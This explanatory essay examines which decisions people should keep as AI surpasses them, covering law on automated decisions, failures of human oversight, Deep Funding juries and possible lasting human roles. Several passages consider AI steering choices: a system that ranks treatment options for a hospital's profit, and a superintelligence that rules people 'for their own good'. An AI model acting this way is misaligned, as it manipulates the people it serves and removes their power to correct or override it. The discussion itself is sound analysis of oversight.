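An innocent man might have to choose between an AI judge that convicts 1 innocent person in 100 and a human judge who convicts 3. He may value a hearing before another person, but choosing the human would triple his risk of a wrongful conviction. A guilty man has a different reason to choose the human, who is more likely to acquit him by mistake. A poll that recorded only which judge people preferred would not show whether those who chose the human respected human judgement or hoped for an error.

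Green cites 2018 research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Those reactions matter, but they don't show how many extra mistakes people would accept to avoid an algorithm. People may also expect the algorithm to make more mistakes, in which case their preference for human decisions is partly about accuracy.

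Tal Zarsky has suggested that members of a privileged majority prefer human decisions because they can rely on human bias in their favour. Danaher discusses this suggestion without endorsing it, and notes that programmers can build the same biases into algorithms. But if Zarsky is even partly right, a majority's preference for human judges is poor evidence that everyone is better off with them.

An experiment could measure how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. Researchers could have participants work for a bonus, then let them choose whether a person or an AI system would check their work and decide whether to pay the bonus. They would tell participants both error rates and raise the human's until those who had chosen the person switched to the AI. If most switched as soon as the human was slightly worse, they would be placing little value on a human decision in itself.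 The stakes would be far lower than in a criminal trial, though, so the result might not apply there.

### What the law requires

As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

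The right in Article 22, like a patient's right to refuse treatment, doesn't depend on anyone's accuracy. But the article doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. According to Green, European regulators have since advised that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, people should be able to understand a system's limitations, intervene and override its output, according to Digi.no, a Norwegian technology site. Article 14, which covers human oversight, also requires designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Green cites evidence that this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

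These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into other products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The recitals of the postponing law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The same law weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees working with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

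Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, calls for human approval only at critical and irreversible steps, Digi.no reports. Between those steps, technical limits restrict what agents can do, and other agents monitor them for unusual behaviour. This avoids sending people so many requests that they start approving them without reading. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps are critical, and an agent could take a long series of harmless-looking steps whose combined effect is irreversible.

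### Why a human signature may protect nobody

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches and argued that none works reliably:

| What the policy relies on | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions | 20 | A token human approval is enough to avoid them |
| Human discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule it in the wrong cases |
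| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and the usual aids don't make people better overseers |

His evidence includes London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion can add bias as well as remove it.

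Some official guidance would make this worse. According to Green, regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 1 case in 100 and a reviewer overrules it in 5 of every 100. Even if she catches the one mistake, her other four changes replace right answers with wrong ones. Frequent disagreement suggests careful review only when the algorithm is often wrong, so a rule that rewards disagreement will do more harm as AI improves.

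Green finds a similar confusion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is pointless if it can never change a sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove its errors.

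Most of this evidence is older than today's language models, and some of it is more favourable to people. Staff who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green's critique is mainly about whether oversight prevents harm, so it doesn't refute the reasons for reserving decisions for people that are unrelated to accuracy. It does show that a signature can't satisfy those reasons. A caseworker who never reads the requests can't explain a refusal to the applicant, and her approval doesn't express anybody's consent.

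Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. People would exercise most of their control when deciding whether and how to use the system, and the argument from consent is also most convincing at that stage.

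### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for systems they could hardly control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas these people protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. As the nose rose further, the readings became so extreme that the computer rejected them and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot then lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid again and the warning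 returned.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that designers have divided control between pilots and computers, while responsibility has stayed with the pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

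Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but the chief was the one who could have stopped the department from using the system.

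The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. Press reports blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators had no way of seeing the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. The nearest person is easier to blame when a crash is on the news the same day.

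A law that requires human approval can undermine accountability, because it gives everyone else someone to blame. To avoid this, courts and regulators could ask what the approver knew, how long she had to decide, and whether her employer would have punished her for refusing. If she had ten seconds per case and a quota to meet, most of the responsibility should go to whoever set the quota.

### The price of a human decision

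Keeping people in charge can also be wrong. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 1 per cent of decisions and people make them in 3 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions, people will make 200 more mistakes than the AI. If the decisions are cancer diagnoses, some patients will die because of those extra mistakes. If they are bail decisions, some defendants will go to jail unnecessarily, and those defendants may be disproportionately Black.

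Danaher takes this drawback seriously. He thinks a legitimate process needs both good results and fair treatment of the people involved. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. But fair treatment isn't enough either, because a court could treat everyone with respect and still keep reaching terrible verdicts. His view doesn't settle how to weigh results against fair treatment, so we have to look at particular decisions.

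None of the reasons for reserving diagnosis for doctors justifies 200 mistakes. A hospital can answer for an AI system's errors, and a doctor can explain to the patient a diagnosis she didn't make. Whether a tumour is cancerous also isn't something anyone needs to consent to.

Decisions about public benefits are different, because an applicant may have a good case that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. But the agency can offer a human appeal without having people decide every claim. Suppose the AI makes 100 mistakes, all of them refusals of people who qualify. Eighty of those people appeal, and so do 320 people whom the AI was right to refuse. Human reviewers correct 40 of the 80 wrong refusals, but also wrongly approve 32 of the other 320 appeals. That leaves 60 wrong refusals and 32 wrong approvals, so even with quite poor reviewers, the appeal would reduce the total number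 of mistakes from 100 to 92.

The 20 people who never appealed would not benefit from this, and Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. The agency could have someone phone every applicant before a refusal became final. That would cost more but would uncover facts the system lacks, such as a stay in hospital.

Criminal trials have the best claim to a human judge, because the state is condemning someone and ought to do so through a person who can answer for it. They are also where a wrongful decision does some of the worst harm. A court could reduce the conflict by convicting only when a human judge and an AI system both found the defendant guilty. Suppose half of 10,000 defendants are guilty, and each judge's error rate is the same for guilty and innocent people:

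| Who must find the defendant guilty | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 150 | 150 |
| AI system | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 at most | 150 to 200 |

With the human judge, no more innocent people would go to prison than if the AI decided alone, but 100 to 150 more guilty people would go free, and some of them would commit further crimes. Courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt already accept that some guilty people will go free. The judge would have to reach her verdict before she saw the AI's, because if she simply followed it, the AI would in effect decide the case.

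For some decisions, the comparison between 1 and 3 per cent makes no sense. Nobody can count the mistakes in an immigration policy until a society has decided what the policy is for. The same goes for the prostate patient's choice between surgery and monitoring. Even if an AI system could predict what he wants better than he can, he will live with most of the consequences, which gives him a much stronger claim to decide than a judge has when someone else will serve the sentence.

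## What could a lasting human role look like?

A patient can keep the right to choose his treatment and still have very little to do if an AI system finds, ranks and explains the options. People who expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything have suggested six forms of lasting role. People could set goals for AI to carry out, hold a veto over its proposals, write its rules together, or live on the income from owning it. They could also provide things that others value because a human provides them, or merge with machines.

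The forms differ in how much people would have to understand, what would stop others from removing them, how many people would take part, and what could go wrong.

### Setting goals for AI to carry out

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argued in a 2025 essay that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel. Ethereum supporters had already begun to try this with Deep Funding, which divides money among the thousands of free software projects Ethereum depends on. Nobody could assess them all, so AI models propose how much each project deserves, and human jurors compare a small sample of projects, two at a time. The jurors' verdicts determine which models to trust for the rest. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, likens this to a teacher who grades 100 of 1,000 assignments and leaves the others to AI.

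Buterin prefers an open market of competing AI models, judged by a human jury, to having one AI system govern. According to ForkLog, he thinks this arrangement gives outsiders a reason to find and fix a model's faults quickly.

*Deep Funding Jury Analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) reports that the first jury had 51 members, who made 611 comparisons and typically spent one to three minutes on each. When two jurors judged the same pair, they agreed 63 per cent of the time on Ethereum's core projects and 89 per cent on a more varied group. If every pair had a right answer and jurors judged independently, these figures would mean that each juror was right about 75 per cent of the time on the core projects and 94 per cent on the varied group. But the samples were small, and some jurors may have disagreed because they wanted different things for Ethereum.

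Small inputs can have large effects that the person steering does not see. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of the project's later voting software, describes a juror who rated the programming language Solidity as 999 times more valuable than a tool called Remix. Combined with the other votes, this gave Solidity about a quarter of the funding. The juror could not have known this because the software did not show the consequences.

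The later round was also the first to distribute real money, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Despite publicity from Buterin, only about 20 people finished the task. The developer concluded that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the software, and suggested requiring projects to take part before they could receive money. Humanity's choice of goals for AI would matter far more than this funding round, but many people might still leave that choice to whoever was most interested.

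### Who chooses when the AI draws up the list?

Directing a very capable system can take very little information. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because each of ten yes-or-no answers can halve the number of remaining plans until one is left. Not counting how strongly the jurors felt, the first Deep Funding jury's 611 comparisons contained about as much information as 76 letters of plain computer text.

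Nobody can study 1,024 treatment plans, however, so a patient would normally choose from a short list. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and their value to him follows a normal distribution. The best plan is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but if he sees three plans picked at random, the best of them is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above it.

An AI system that shared his values exactly could list the three best plans instead. The table shows this case and three others in which the AI ranks the plans by a score that matches his values less closely. The figures are approximate, in standard deviations from the average plan.

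| Correlation between the AI's ranking and his values | Average of the three plans listed | Plan he chooses | What his choice adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| −0.5 | −1.50 | −0.76 | 0.74 |

He chooses freely in every row and always picks the best plan he sees. His choice adds at most 0.85, but how the AI selects the list changes his result by as much as 4. In the last row, he ends up with a worse-than-average plan. That could happen if a hospital trained the system to favour its most profitable treatments and patients tended to dislike those.

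The patient might not notice, because he never sees the plans that the AI left out. One safeguard would be to add a few plans that someone other than the AI picked at random. If patients often preferred those, the AI would be selecting badly. An AI system from another company could also draw up its own list.

Deep Funding shows how easily AI's influence on a result grows. AI software discarded more than half of 13,099 possible links between projects before anyone reviewed them, then estimated how much each remaining link mattered. Project maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven entries in each list. They made useful corrections, such as giving more weight to a project that mattered for future work the AI did not know about. But they were editing the AI's answer, which is easier than producing their own and leaves more of the result to the AI.

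Jurors who compared whole projects also saw a suggestion about which project to prefer and AI-written summaries, which the developer had designed to match each project's expected rank. They liked the summaries. But if jurors are supposed to judge AI proposals, showing them an AI's verdict first makes their own verdicts less independent.

Buterin has argued for involving people earlier. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that he dislikes the rush to make AI act autonomously and wants models that people can steer and edit as they go. Ten choices between two directions, made while the AI is working, also add up to 10 bits, but the patient could rule out surgery at the first step, before the AI worked on plans that involved it. The AI could still influence him through which questions it asked and how it worded them.

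### A veto over what the AI proposes

A person with a veto has to understand each proposal well enough to judge it, though she doesn't have to come up with goals. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested a "leash" that AI models would enforce on themselves. A model would need a human's approval before a consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. Since clicking a button would not be enough, the AI might have to teach the person the background, then quiz her to check that she understood the costs and benefits.

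Schulman thinks developers could start on this now, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password is also harder for criminals to exploit. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* says more broadly that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. Law could also support a veto. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Malaysia has proposed a right to review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the system.

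Informed approval takes a lot of time. If an AI-run company made 1,000 consequential decisions a day and each took 20 minutes to explain, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days to approve them. Schulman expects strong pressure to remove human approval because it would slow companies down. He is even more worried that regulators would require it where it did no good. His example is New York's subway trains, which he says still have conductors because their union lobbied for them.

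In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that differences in speed and complexity of thought would make human control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless, even if it were perfectly aligned. If an AI thought 100 times as fast as a person, it would do 100 days' worth of thinking while the person spent a day on one decision. The difference in speed would matter greatly in a fast-moving cyberattack, but much less for a patient with a slow-growing tumour, who can safely take a week to decide.

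A veto gives a patient little influence over what the AI proposes. Suppose that leaving his tumour untreated is worth 0 to him and the best treatment is worth 10. An AI that served the hospital's budget could offer him only a cheap treatment worth 1. He would have good reason to accept it, even after passing a quiz about its benefits and drawbacks, unless he knew a better one existed.

### Making the rules together

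People could influence what AI proposes by writing the rules it follows. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a small experiment of this kind. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

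OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to its rules. After hearing what participants wanted, it made the final decisions itself, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It said it would be less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. OpenAI had also selected the prompts and prepared the answers that people could rank, much as the patient ranks plans from a list that somebody else has drawn up. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

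Human judgement did help somewhat in interpreting the experiment's answers. A researcher who read people's explanations of one conversation inferred that they would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that an automated method missed. OpenAI expects automation to cope better with larger numbers of participants, but warns that people may find the results less legitimate if they can't understand how the system reached them.

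OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that public feedback mechanisms should help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. For that to happen, the public would need a way to impose changes that OpenAI didn't want. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2026) criticises the opposite approach, in which a few companies or states control powerful technology for the sake of safety. It says this approach sacrifices participation because it assumes that involving the public would be too slow or dangerous, or would lead to worse decisions.

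Everyone could in principle take part in making the rules, but each person would then have very little influence. One person might occasionally change the result in a group of 1,000, but almost never in a group of eight billion. Humanity could therefore have complete authority over AI while hardly anyone felt they were deciding anything.

### Owning the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. These owners would need to understand very little, because AI could manage their investments too. At a return of 5 per cent, someone would need $800,000 in investments to live on $40,000 a year.

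Many people own far less than that. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent own no shares. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If everyone's wealth were in a fund that owned a share of everything, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now, whereas no country has ever recorded a Gini coefficient for income above 0.63.

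Trammell and Patel expect the actual result to be worse. Poorer people who own anything often own a house, which does little to help produce chips or robots, while rich investors can buy shares in private AI companies. Rich people also tend to save more. If two people each invested $1 million at 10 per cent a year, one who reinvested half of the income would have about $11.5 million after 50 years, while one who reinvested a fifth would have about $2.7 million. Today, extra machines become less valuable when there aren't enough workers to use them, which limits such gaps. Full automation would remove this limit, so Trammell and Patel think only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

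The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law never changes (Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, summarised in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*). This is a serious weakness of ownership as a human role, because shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owners' claims. Owners would still depend on people controlling the state, or on AI systems respecting the law.

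### Being valued for being human

Thompson is more hopeful that people will find new work that others value, as they did when machines took over most farming. AI might do much of that new work too, except where customers want a person to do it. Chess players still win prize money although a phone can beat them, because people enjoy watching humans compete. Similarly, a patient might want a human nurse to sit with him the night before an operation.

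Such work could support a lot of people even if it were a small part of the economy. Workers in rich countries have historically received 60 to 80 per cent of income. If AI increased total income from 100 to 1,000 and people spent 7 per cent of it on work that only humans could do, wages would total 70, about what they are now. But if most of that income belonged to a few owners, everyone else's jobs would depend on those owners' tastes.

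These workers would have to understand other people, but they wouldn't need any influence over AI. Demand for them would also fall if customers came to prefer artificial company or couldn't tell it from human company. A law requiring companies to disclose that a companion is artificial would help customers tell the difference, but it wouldn't help if they preferred artificial company.

### Joining with the machine

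Musk's early response to superintelligence was to propose that humans merge with it. MyToken reports that Buterin has also called for integrating AI with neurotechnology. A person with a brain implant might draw on an AI system's knowledge as easily as on her own memory.

An implant that let a person send instructions to an AI faster would not help her much in choosing between plans. She can already pick one plan out of 1,024 by typing a four-digit number, which takes a couple of seconds. She would spend most of her time working out what the plans involved, so the implant would have to improve her understanding of them.

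Conitzer argues that people may lack the concepts to direct a superintelligence, but he explicitly assumes that they don't enhance their own minds. An implant that let someone think about infectious disease as well as the AI does might solve this problem, which other human roles leave open.

If a brain implant connected a person to an AI, her own part in the thinking would shrink as the AI did more of it. An option the AI suggested might feel like her own idea, so she might not realise that the AI had chosen what she thought about. An implant that can send information into the brain might also change what its user wants. The company that maintained the implant could raise the price or withdraw the service. People who couldn't afford an implant, or didn't want one, would be left out.

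### How the forms compare

| Form | What people must understand | What protects their role | Who takes part | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | What they want and where it may lead | Control over the AI's training and instructions | Anyone willing to do it | AI narrows the choices first |
| Veto | Each proposal and its alternatives | The AI's design, or the law | Managers, officials and those affected | Too many requests, or no good alternative |
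| Making rules together | The rules and their likely effects | Laws that bind developers | Potentially everyone | Organisers choose the questions and ignore the answers |
| Ownership | Very little | Property law | A few, unless governments redistribute | Extreme inequality, or the end of legal protection |
| Human-provided services | Other people | Customers' preferences | Potentially many | Customers accept a substitute |
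| Joining with AI | More than people can now | Control over the implant | Those who can afford it and want it | The human part becomes negligible |

Competition threatens all six forms, though in different ways. Ownership and human-provided services require the least of people but give them the least influence, because someone could live comfortably on either without affecting anything AI does. Vetoes and collective rules give people more influence, but only if companies and governments have to respect them.

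The forms could also support each other. People can use a vote on the rules more easily if they have an income and time to think, and a tax on capital is easier to pass if people without capital can still vote. Losing political power would be more serious than losing any one form of work, because it would make the other forms harder to defend.

### Being served without being asked

People could also do well without having any say in decisions, as a well-kept dog does. Its owner feeds it, takes it to the vet and wants it to be happy, but also decides whether to have it neutered.

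An AI system might try to serve people by working out what they would want if they were better informed. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster" and had developed further together. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec suggests that this volition probably exists but people can never fully know it, partly because they can't foresee what future technology will make possible.

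The case for accepting such an arrangement is that an AI that understood people well enough might give them better lives than they would choose for themselves. It would also spare them a great deal of work, which the shortage of Deep Funding jurors suggests some would welcome. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes the fear that a future outside human control would be bad by human standards. It also includes the counterargument that people already use software that is far better than they are at many decisions, and this doesn't generally leave them powerless.

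That reply works for software that carries out its users' wishes. A driver who lets satellite navigation pick the route has still chosen the destination and can ignore the directions. A superintelligence that also chose the destination and would not let anyone leave the car would be very different.

Working out what better-informed people would want also involves choices that information can't settle. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knew there were no ghosts could ignore these people's wishes or respect the customs that express them.

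Another objection draws on Growiec's argument that people generally try to control their surroundings, and that humanity as a whole would not want to be subordinate to anything else. If he is right, an AI that ruled people for their own good would deny them one of the things they want most. It could leave them some decisions to satisfy their desire for control, but they would keep those decisions only as long as the AI allowed it.

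Letting AI make decisions seems acceptable where people can end the arrangement. A patient who lets software choose his treatment, and can change his mind before it starts, has delegated the decision. If people couldn't take decisions back, they would be relying on the AI to have understood them correctly from the start and to care about them forever.

### Keeping the answer open

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people should not yet commit to a final arrangement. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as preventing catastrophes. *How to make the future better*, from the same year, recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path.

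In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes an intermediate goal he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people could still reach a very good future, even if they don't yet know what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before she knows what she wants to do. Earlier generations imagined perfect societies that look terrible today, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. He therefore proposes reducing the risk of catastrophe, preserving a wide range of options, and helping people reflect on their values and debate them well. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had previously proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would reflect on and debate its values before deciding what to aim for.

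This gives people a role even if AI is better at nearly everything, because they would be working out what they want. It also favours arrangements they could reverse. People can amend a rule or move the threshold for a veto, provided they keep the power to do so. Merging with a machine through an implant could be harder to undo, because the implant might change whether its user wanted to undo it. Ownership could also become permanent. Trammell and Patel warn that AI might give people much more complete control over the wealth they leave to their descendants.

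But keeping options open has drawbacks. MacAskill himself asks whether to develop AI faster to cure diseases or to slow down and become wiser first, and waiting would harm a patient who is dying now. He also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, so people would have to agree on some lasting rules, such as who can take part and how to settle disagreements, before they had finished reflecting.

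Even readers sympathetic to MacAskill's idea disagreed about those rules. One suggested that competitive markets with the right taxes might be the best route to a good future. Another replied that a market can be efficient in the economist's sense while one person does extremely well and eight billion are miserable, so the outcome would depend heavily on redistribution.

### Is a leftover role the wrong picture?

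Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, sees AI as another way of extending human relationships, not as a separate intelligence that will leave people with whatever it can't do. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things that no individual can. He argues that separating AI from people makes it dangerous, because it lacks the feedback that keeps such systems stable, and less useful, because it isn't part of how people produce things and participate in society.

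Weyl gives the example of Japanese factories that followed the kaizen system after the Second World War. These factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped the workers improve their own part of it. He also cites Polis, a tool that Taiwan's government has used to show people how their opinions compare with those of other groups, and where seemingly opposed groups agree. A system like this could help people make the rules for AI together by revealing a compromise that none of them had noticed.

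Human roles can expand, so they aren't a fixed list from which AI removes items one by one. A factory worker who knows more about the whole process can contribute in ways that nobody would have included in her job description. AI could create similar opportunities by explaining to a nurse how a small observation might affect a patient's treatment.

But a collective can become more capable while some of its members lose their roles. A carmaker that replaces its assembly workers with robots is still a collective intelligence in Weyl's sense. His claim that AI is less useful when it works apart from people depends on the task, since AI agents did well at research when they had a score to improve. Whether people keep their roles also depends on their rights within the collective. Taiwan can't dismiss its citizens the way a carmaker can dismiss workers once robots do the job better.
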